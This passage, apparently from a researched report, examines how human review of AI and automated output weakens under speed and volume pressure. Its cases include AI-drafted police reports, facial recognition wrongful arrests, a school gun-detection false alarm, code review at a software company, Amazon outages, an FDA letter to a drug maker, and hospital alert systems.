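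An EFF investigation published in July 2025 found that Draft One saved neither the original draft nor the edited versions, so drafts could not be compared with the reports officers submitted. Officers copied the text out of the program and pasted it into their report. EFF found that it was often impossible to tell from the records departments released which parts the software had written, so an officer who rewrote half the draft would look the same as one who changed nothing.

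Axon told Ars Technica, in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. Without the drafts, neither Axon's customers nor its critics can establish how often officers do this, and nobody can calculate from ordinary police work how often drafts contain errors or how often officers catch them.

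Senior officers cannot easily tell which reports AI has drafted. ACLU of Oregon describes an experiment in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, read 80 reports, 20 of which Draft One had drafted. They were no better than chance at identifying the AI-drafted ones, so supervisors who want to examine AI drafts more closely need them to be labelled. The result does not show that the AI-drafted reports were worse, and on some measures of the text they were better.

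In Heber City, Utah, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background during a police call, and the department's AI software wrote a report in which the officer turned into a frog. The department kept using AI but added more review. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that such absurd mistakes are the safest, since no sergeant would approve them. A more dangerous draft might say that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. That change can help justify a search or a shooting, and it is harder to notice because both versions read equally well.

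Drafting from audio also creates omissions. If a suspect raises his empty hands and no one mentions it aloud, the draft will leave it out, and the officer has to remember to add it. A frightened officer may not have noticed the hands, whether the report is drafted from audio or written from scratch.

The prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged caution as more Michigan departments adopted the software (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In November the prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their reports (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). A City of Berkeley report (2026) recommends that the council wait for further research or ask a research institution to help design a pilot. Berkeley would lose little by waiting, because the best trial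 found no time saving.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

Facial recognition software can compare a still from a shop's camera with millions of photographs in minutes. It ranks faces by similarity, so it can produce a convincing candidate even when the culprit is not in the database. Police policies therefore commonly treat a match as a lead, and detectives are supposed to look for independent evidence, such as fingerprints or phone records, before arresting anyone.

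In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on records from 23 American police departments. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had used facial recognition matches to arrest people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match". The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests at that point, but that number includes only people who managed to clear their names, so it does not show the error rate. Laboratory tests of the algorithms do not show it either, because they do not measure how blurred the footage is in real cases or what detectives do with a match.

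Photo line-ups can fail to catch a facial recognition error. In Detroit, software matched footage of a watch thief with an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. Police put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. The line-up was a weak check because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the footage, so a person comparing the same images was likely to choose him too. Even a genuine eyewitness can make this mistake if the software has searched millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's.

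Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows a match without other evidence. This rule addresses the cause better than telling officers to be careful, because it requires evidence that does not depend on how a person's face looks.

A case that became public in March 2026 shows the same weakness. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had committed bank fraud, and facial recognition pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to the broadcaster WDAY, a detective compared the bank's footage with her driving licence and social media photos and concluded she looked like the suspect. Officers arrested her in July 2025. Her lawyer later obtained bank records showing she had been in Tennessee, more than a thousand miles away, at the time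 of the fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve, after she had spent more than five months in jail.

The software wrongly proposed a similar-looking stranger, as such software sometimes does. The detective then repeated the comparison by eye. Checking where Lipps had been would have taken perhaps a few days of requesting records, but Lipps was not about to harm anyone in the meantime. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged errors in the investigation.

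### The false gun alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert software, which scans live video from school cameras for guns, mistook his empty crisp packet for a weapon. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found nothing.

People had examined the alert before the police came. Omnilert told the BBC that its staff reviewed the image and forwarded it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The school's principal, Katie Smith, wrote to parents that the safety team quickly cancelled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon. Smith did not realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station for support.

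The software therefore raised a false alert, which Omnilert's reviewers let through and the safety team caught. A count of detected errors would include this as a success for the safety team. The error still escaped, because the correction did not reach the person who was about to act. An agency that measures its detection rate should count only the errors that review stops in time.

Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had "functioned as intended". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done its job by alerting people who could take a look. The county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Each statement may be fair about one part of the process, but the failure was in how the parts were connected. The district could have withheld alerts from principals until the safety team had confirmed them, which would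 have delayed warnings of a real attack by some seconds, or it could have required the team to telephone the school after every cancellation.

None of these accounts gave a false-alarm rate, which matters when software watches so many cameras. If a district had 7,000 cameras and each raised one false alarm every ten years, the safety team would receive about two a day. Guns in schools are rare enough that almost every alert would be false, and staff who dismiss two false alarms a day might eventually dismiss a real one.

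The software can also miss a gun. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's system. The system raised no alert because, school officials said, he was too far from the cameras for it to recognise the gun. Human review could not have helped, since reviewers see only the images that the software flags.

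## What has happened in industry?

Software companies keep a record of every change to their code, including who reviewed it and whether anyone later reversed it. Researchers can therefore measure how much review remains after AI speeds up the work. Police forces and benefits offices seldom record this. At the company with the best data, the number of changes tripled while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, so a sudden fall in quality is unlikely, but slower damage remains possible. The evidence from physical industry is much thinner. The clearest case is a small American drug maker that let AI write its specifications and procedures and did not check them.

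### A target of twice as many changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, puts no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools.

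The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of them. More developers were also submitting changes, so the total volume grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

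AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes in other developers' output over the same months. They estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, in early 2026, and they cannot tell from the data how much of it came from AI. The reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

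### Where the extra changes went

The table shows how people reviewed the changes before the increase and at the end of the study. The figures in its last two columns are rough because they combine the published shares with the growth in volume.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Before, of 100 changes | After, of 310 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
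| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before despite the fall from 39 to 21 per cent, so the fall does not show that they stopped making an effort. The increase, from 39 to 65, roughly matches the growth in the number of reviewers. A study by He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number of changes that reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of detailed review per person was nearly fixed, and most of the additional changes went through without it. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

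This pattern fits overload at least as well as growing trust in AI. It resembles the earlier queue model, in which a sensible reviewer with a long backlog lets more drafts through unread. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a reviewer can read twenty lines carefully and find nothing to add. But if silent approvals double and reviewers have no more time for each, some probably get a quicker look.

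The share of changes that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and late in the study the company began to let software approve some changes on its own. Automated review shortened the wait, though its quality is a separate question. The slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and this figure later fell. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. The company regained its speed by letting more changes bypass its careful reviewers, who were no faster than before the increase.

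Letting some changes skip human review can be reasonable if the company chooses the right ones. Correcting a spelling mistake on a help page needs less scrutiny than altering how the software handles passwords. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. They also recommend setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output, because the company's own measure, the number of merged changes, showed that work had sped up but not that review had declined.

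### What a flat reversal rate can show

When a change breaks something, developers often reverse it by restoring the previous version. The share of changes that were reversals fell slightly, though it should have risen if less thorough review had let through many more serious faults. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

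These figures could have stayed flat despite less human review for several reasons. The AI's drafts may have contained fewer errors than human ones, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may rarely have caught this kind of fault. Any of these would be good news for the company, and the data are consistent with all three.

A flat share can still mean more trouble for customers, because the number of changes grew so much. Changes per developer grew 1.8 times, reversals 1.4 times and bug fixes 2.6 times. He and colleagues did not have the company's list of reported faults, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Their two-week comparison also counts only fixes by the author of the original change, so it leaves out faults that a colleague repaired.

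Reversals also reveal only faults that someone notices quickly and can trace to a particular change. A security hole that no attacker has found yet does not lead to a reversal, and neither does a calculation copied into five places, although the next developer to change it may miss a copy. AI's share of the work rose most steeply after November 2025 and the study ended the following April, so much of the code that had received little human review was less than six months old when it ended.

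Other research on these slower-developing problems is mixed. He and several colleagues had earlier found that open-source projects adopting Cursor, an AI coding tool, sped up in the short term but became more complex in the long term. In a controlled experiment by another team, developers had no more difficulty modifying code that others had written with AI than code written without it. He and his colleagues therefore conclude that their company did not suffer a sudden drop in quality, but they leave open whether problems will appear later.

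### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether individual reviewers in open-source projects changed how they treat AI-written code, which the company's figures do not show. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI coding agents between January and July 2025. The reviewers approved 28 per cent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 per cent in the last tenth. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

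Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38 per cent in January to 29 per cent in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The AI-written changes did not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to AI-written code and, as their workload grew, examined it less.

Better code would also produce much the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults will approve more and comment less even if they are just as careful. The companies behind the agents updated them during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They point out that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks. To settle the question,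 someone would have to plant known errors in AI-written changes and see whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of them than beginners.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reported a more alarming figure from the same collection of AI-written changes. Of 33,596 changes, 61 per cent had no recorded review and another 23 per cent had reviews only from AI. However, many open-source projects review little of their code, whoever writes it. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the AI-written ones and 30.8 per cent of the human-written ones. The 61 per cent also includes any silent approvals, because the data did not distinguish them from no review.

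Reviews of AI-written and human-written changes differed more in what people wrote than in how often they took part. About 26 per cent of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. A manager who measures scrutiny by counting comments would include these instructions. The same caution applies to the length of conversations. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations about AI-written code lasted 11.8 per cent more rounds than those about human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect closer examination, but they also include the AI agent's replies.

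### What developers say about their own reviews

Developers generally say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Some 61 per cent said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one. They also relied less on automated tests and more on working through the critical cases themselves.

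These are stated intentions, and behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complicated. If this holds in ordinary work, reviewers will let more errors through when AI-written changes are larger and more intricate, even if they sincerely distrust the AI.

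A survey at one large multinational software company found that reviewers often fall short of their own standards. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers who had heavy review loads or had used AI for review, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The table shows some of the problems developers reported, and whether each had become more or less common since AI began to help write the code.

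| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The last row shows another check that disappears when people stop doing the work themselves. Reviewers used to be able to ask the author why the code worked the way it did, but one interviewee now often hears only that the AI did it. Another interviewee described a change to email software that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the change.

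Of the reviewers who had used AI for review or seen its comments, 78 per cent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 per cent said it had made them worse. Many also said they now focus more on design and purpose because software catches the small mistakes. That is a better use of an experienced engineer's time, provided the software does catch them.

Developers who used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are already overloaded, which would explain the difference even if the tools do no harm. Only 9 per cent of the people they contacted responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. People also tend to remember earlier workloads as lighter than they were. The survey is better evidence that many reviewers feel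 rushed than of how many errors they miss.

Managers can add to the rush. One interviewee said performance reviews at their workplace rewarded engineers for merging three changes a week. Another described colleagues who want an approval and "don't want a review".

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. In the worst, customers could not check out, see their account details or view prices for about six hours. The company's engineers discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March, and the Financial Times published details of an internal briefing note written for the meeting.

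According to a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an Amazon note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months. It listed their characteristics as including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many customers. The contributing factors included new use of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note.

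Fortune (2026) relayed the newspaper's account of an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's technology. He reportedly planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get approval from a more senior engineer for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and described the meeting as a routine weekly review. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

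The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The note covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered the incidents of about a week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written" and could include an engineer acting on an AI's advice. But the deleted line alone does not show that AI caused the earlier incidents. It may have been a suspicion that the writers dropped for good reason, and outsiders have no list of the incidents and their causes.

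The dispute about approvals may also depend on wording. Business Insider later reported, according to NDTV, that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of its most critical systems, which requires engineers to get two reviews before releasing a change. If that rule applies to every change, whether a person or AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a new rule for AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the aim as adding "controlled friction" to high-impact changes. Amazon thus chose to give up some speed on its most critical systems, regardless of how much AI was to blame.

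Even by Amazon's own account, one outage began with something close to automation bias, when an engineer accepted a machine's advice although better information presumably existed elsewhere in the company. A second code reviewer might not have helped, because the error was in the advice and no AI had written any code. A company that measures its exposure to AI by counting AI-written changes would have missed this incident.

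### A drug maker that left its paperwork to AI

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent on 2 April 2026 to a small manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. It told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how workers must make each product.

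The regulator found that the company had broken quality control rules by not reviewing these documents properly. The company had also distributed its products without process validation, the tests that show whether a manufacturing process reliably produces the intended product. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

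As with drafted clinical notes, reading the documents alone probably would not have revealed what was missing, especially to someone who did not know that the law requires process validation. The inspectors noticed the omission because they started from the regulations and checked whether the company had met each one. FDA now insists that, if production resumes, an authorised person in the company's quality unit review and clear any AI output. That review will help only if the person knows the rules independently of the AI.

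Purolea is weak evidence about AI in manufacturing generally. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. A business run like this might have broken the rules with documents from any source, and AI may even have given it better paperwork than it would otherwise have had. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), a lawyer says the FDA's letter does not mean the agency opposes AI. The case shows how an omission can pass from a draft into a real product, but not how often that happens.

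Workplace safety documents can contain the same kind of error. Suppose a manager asks an AI to write a risk assessment for a paint workshop and forgets to mention that staff clean their tools with a flammable solvent. The draft may cover ladders, lifting and dust well but contain nothing about fire. The manager will find sensible advice when reading the draft at a desk, but will see the solvent on the shelf if they take the draft into the workshop. Checking the workshop takes longer than reading the draft, so an organisation that adopted the software to save time may be tempted to skip that check.

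### When a company cannot take a mistake back

Automation can also improve physical inspection, since a machine may measure far more often than a person can look. Equipment mounted on a train can measure the shape of the track every time the train runs. But a system that measures only shape cannot find a missing bolt or a blocked drain, which an inspector on foot might notice. If a railway uses the equipment to justify fewer visual inspections, it may find more faults in the track's shape but fewer missing bolts and blocked drains.

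Suppose a stretch of track develops 100 faults a year, of which 80 affect its shape and 20 do not. Inspectors find 70 per cent of each kind in time and miss 30 faults. The railway then adds the measuring equipment and halves the visual inspections. The equipment and inspectors together now find 95 per cent of the shape faults, but the inspectors find only 40 per cent of the others.

| Inspection | Shape faults missed | Other faults missed | Total missed |
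|---|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Equipment and half the visual inspections | 4 | 12 | 16 |

In this invented example, the new process misses just over half as many faults in total, but twice as many of those that only a person could have found. It is safer if all faults are equally dangerous, but may be less safe if the faults that only a person could have found cause most of the derailments. In either case, a railway that published figures only for the faults its equipment can measure would report a large improvement.

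These industries also differ greatly in what they can do after a mistake. A software company can often restore the previous version of its code within minutes of finding a fault, so it can accept somewhat weaker review before release if it watches closely afterwards, at least for changes that it can fully reverse. A drug maker cannot do this once it has shipped a batch. Purolea has stopped production, but unexpired products were still on the market when FDA wrote its letter, and the agency asked how the company would verify that they met their specifications. A recall can retrieve unopened packets, but it cannot help customers who have already used the product. A railway can replace a cracked rail within hours, but it has to find the crack before the rail breaks under a train.

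Software failures are not always reversible either. Restoring the old code does not recover stolen passwords or the sales a shop lost during a six-hour outage. If a billing error goes unnoticed for a year, the company can correct the program in minutes and then spend months finding the customers it overcharged. The flat reversal rate at the company that He and colleagues studied is therefore most reassuring about obvious faults. It is much less reassuring about a hidden error in software that controls a drug dose or a railway signal, where the first sign of trouble may be an injury.

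## When does waiting do more harm than a missed error?

Review takes time, and sometimes the delay does more harm than the errors that review would prevent. If a doctor correctly diagnoses a stroke two hours too late for treatment to help, the patient may never speak again, but a count of wrong decisions would not include the case. Hospitals provide the best evidence that faster decisions help, although in the studies below the software only alerted a clinician, who decided what to do.

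### Getting stroke patients to surgery

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can sometimes pull it out through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. The longer the blockage lasts, the less brain tissue they can save. Nearly three quarters of stroke patients in England first go to their nearest hospital, which usually cannot do the procedure, so someone there has to recognise the blockage on a scan and arrange a transfer.

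Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), followed 26 hospitals that introduced software to help doctors read stroke scans. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3 to 4.6 per cent at these hospitals and from 1.6 to 2.6 per cent at other English hospitals. Patients who needed a transfer left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes if doctors had used the software and 192 minutes if they had not. With or without the software, 10.5 per cent of patients died in hospital.

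The software may not deserve credit for the full 64 minutes. Doctors did not use it for 46 per cent of patients, who tended to have milder strokes and more disability beforehand. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for others, such as how busy the hospital was. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer or hold share options in it. On the other hand, 69 per cent of the comparison hospitals had adopted similar software by the end, which would make its benefit look smaller. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that every stroke centre in England has had such tools since summer 2024, so there are no longer any centres without them to use as a comparison.

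A randomised trial found a smaller time saving. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) switched on AI alerts at four Houston-area hospitals one at a time, in a mostly random order. The software analysed each scan in under five minutes on average and alerted the whole stroke team by phone. Team members could check the images and message each other in the same app. The time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11 minutes, from a median of about 100.

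The trial found no clear difference in disability after 90 days, but with 243 patients it could easily have missed a benefit. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 per cent, which seems too large a drop for the 11 minutes saved to explain, and the researchers suggest that the later patients may have had less dangerous strokes. The trial included only people who had a thrombectomy, so it cannot show how many alerts were false or how many blockages the software missed.

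*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) found that decisions were no faster with the software. In two Catalan hospitals where a neurologist assesses stroke patients by video, the median time from arrival to a transfer request was 59 minutes before the hospitals introduced the software and 61 minutes afterwards. Patients still reached thrombectomy 31 minutes sooner, probably because the local hospitals had started doing more of the detailed artery scans themselves, which left the specialist hospital with fewer to repeat.

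The neurologists kept the final decision, and the results suggest they were right to. The software could estimate the chance of a blockage from a basic scan, before anyone took a detailed one. Of the 61 patients who had such an estimate and went on to have a thrombectomy, the software had rated 20 as unlikely to have a blockage. The hospitals would not have transferred those 20 if they had transferred only the patients it rated as likely to have one.

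### Noticing that a patient is getting worse

Patients on a ward can deteriorate for hours before anyone calls for help. Nurses often sense trouble early and start checking a patient more frequently. CONCERN, an early-warning system, detects this pattern in the nurses' records and shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly. The icon does not interrupt anyone, and staff decide how to respond.

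*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or carry on as usual, covering 60,893 hospital stays. Patients whose teams used the system had a 36 per cent lower risk of dying and a 25 per cent higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The trial appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

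The researchers counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the stay. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there, the death did not count, so more transfers could make the death rate look better than it was. In the raw numbers, there were about 40 fewer deaths per 10,000 stays with CONCERN and only about 18 more transfers, so the extra transfers don't seem to explain the whole difference. Comparing all deaths, whatever came before them, would be more convincing.

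The evidence for a simpler sepsis alert is weaker. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat quickly. Critical Care Reviews analyses SCREEN, a 2025 trial with 60,055 admissions in five Saudi hospitals. An alert appeared when a patient's breathing, blood pressure and mental state met a fixed rule. The comparison wards used the same rule, but staff did not see the alerts. The death rate was 3.2 per cent with visible alerts and 3.1 per cent without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with visible alerts. The adjustment was reasonable because wards switched to visible alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic and the later patients were different, but the benefit depends entirely on it.

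More patients on the alert wards needed kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis (4.5 against 3.6 per cent), and slightly more caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. The alerts may have led doctors to treat some patients too aggressively. Even when the alert was visible, only 14 per cent of the patients who triggered it had the recommended blood test for lactate within 12 hours, compared with 10 per cent when it was hidden.

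### Repairing software while attackers are using the flaw

An organisation that tests a security update for three weeks before installing it is less likely to break its own systems, but attackers may use those weeks to exploit the flaw it fixes. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and defer the rest.

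CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: the system is exposed to the internet, an attacker can fully automate the attack, the attack gives control of the system, and attackers are already using the flaw. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must look for signs that someone has already broken in. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1 per cent of flaws were this urgent, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. An agency can therefore fix the few urgent flaws faster by taking longer over most of the others.

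Three days is a big change, as organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws on CISA's list of those already under attack. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the deadline. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that they can, and that CISA had avoided a 24-hour deadline so that agencies could comply, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and government technology. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that the deadline assumes a fix exists, and that agencies can contact CISA if one is very difficult to install. The deadlines become binding in December 2026, so it is too early to know who is right.

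Even the shortest patching deadline cannot prevent attacks that begin before a flaw is public. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracked 52 prominent exploited flaws, and attackers had a working method for half of them before they were public. Qualys sells security software and chose well-known cases, so its sample probably overstates the danger of a typical flaw. But the finding supports CISA's demand that agencies search for intruders as well as install the update.

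### False alarms are the price of a fast warning

A system that warns early has to act on incomplete evidence, so some of its warnings will be wrong. The number of false warnings depends heavily on how rare the emergency is. The Catalan stroke software detects 87.2 per cent of large blockages on a basic scan and correctly clears 87.7 per cent of patients without one, according to its manufacturer. The table uses these rates to show the results for 1,000 patients with a suspected stroke if 11 per cent have a large blockage, and if only 2 per cent do.

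| Patients with a blockage | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 of 1,000 | 96 | 109 | 53% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 17 | 121 | 87% |

The software is equally good in both rows. A hospital that extends its use from strongly suspected strokes to every patient with a headache will get mostly false alarms.

A few false alarms may be acceptable if they help catch a stroke, but too many slow the response to real ones. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that over 80 per cent need no action. If a nurse spent only 30 seconds on each, one patient's alarms would take nearly seven hours a day. Nurses cope by silencing or ignoring some alarms. In one survey reported in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on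 Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led staff to do this. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse describes a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm was on silent. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped.

A less sensitive system can save more people if it raises fewer false alarms. Suppose one system detects 95 of 100 emergencies but raises so many false alarms that staff respond promptly to only 40 per cent of its warnings. They reach 38 patients in time. A second system detects only 80 of the emergencies, but staff respond promptly to 70 per cent of its warnings and reach 56 patients in time.

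Better predictions can ease this trade-off. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review by Linnen and colleagues in which staff using statistical or machine-learning models had to examine 4.9 patients to find one who was deteriorating, compared with 7.1 for staff using older scoring systems. Training brings only a modest improvement. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 39 per cent of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and 47 per cent afterwards.

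### Sorting decisions by urgency and reversibility

Whether to check before or after acting depends mainly on whether harm grows by the minute and whether the action can be undone.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm grows by the minute** | Act now and check immediately afterwards. *Disconnect a computer that an attacker seems to control.* | Prepare now, but have a person make a short check before the final step. *Thrombectomy, or sending armed police into a school.* |
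| **Harm grows slowly** | Act, then check a sample. *Correct a help page.* | Check fully before acting. *Arrest a fraud suspect, or refuse an asylum claim.* |

The top right-hand box is the hardest, because both haste and delay can do permanent harm. Often the organisation can split the action into a step that is easy to reverse, such as calling an ambulance or assembling a surgical team, and one that is not, such as putting a catheter into someone's brain. The first step can begin during the check, while the second waits for the result. If the team needs 40 minutes to get ready and a doctor needs ten to confirm the scan, doing both at once takes 40 minutes instead of 50, so the check doesn't delay treatment. The drawback is that teams will sometimes assemble for nothing, which is another reason to keep false alarms down.

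If the check delays the procedure, the length of the delay matters. Suppose half of 100 alarms are false and a reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the false ones. Checking then spares 45 people a needless procedure and makes 50 people who need it wait. The check is worthwhile if a needless procedure does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as the wait. Needless brain surgery is clearly worse than a two-minute wait, but it may not be worse than waiting an hour for a specialist to drive in. The case for checking is weaker if the reviewer sometimes rejects true alarms.

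Whether an action is reversible also depends on whether mistakes are corrected in practice. So few patients appeal refused insurance claims that refusals belong in the right-hand column unless the insurer looks for its own mistakes.

### When the deadline is only a target

Managers can call almost anything urgent, and a sceptic may suspect that most deadlines protect the organisation. One test of urgency is what would happen to the affected person if the decision came an hour, a day or a week later. If a software company merges a routine change a day late, its customers will rarely notice, though an engineer may miss a monthly target. The arrest of Angela Lipps over a bank fraud was not urgent either.

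Some targets for speed also reflect a real need. The time from arrival to thrombectomy counts towards a US hospital's certification as a stroke centre, so hospitals benefit from reducing it whether or not patients recover better. But Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite earlier research which found that treating patients 15 minutes sooner measurably reduced disability. The target is useful as long as the hospital also tracks how patients recover.

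Waiting can do serious harm even when the harm is gradual. Patients in Medicare's WISeR pilot who waited weeks for a spinal injection were in pain throughout, and an asylum seeker may spend months unable to plan a life. But ten minutes of careful reading adds almost nothing to a seven-week wait if the file spends most of that time in a queue. If the queue exists because there are too few reviewers, hiring more would also shorten it. Whether to hire them is a budget decision, and calling the delay an emergency makes it too easy to drop the review.

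## How can an organisation measure what speed costs?

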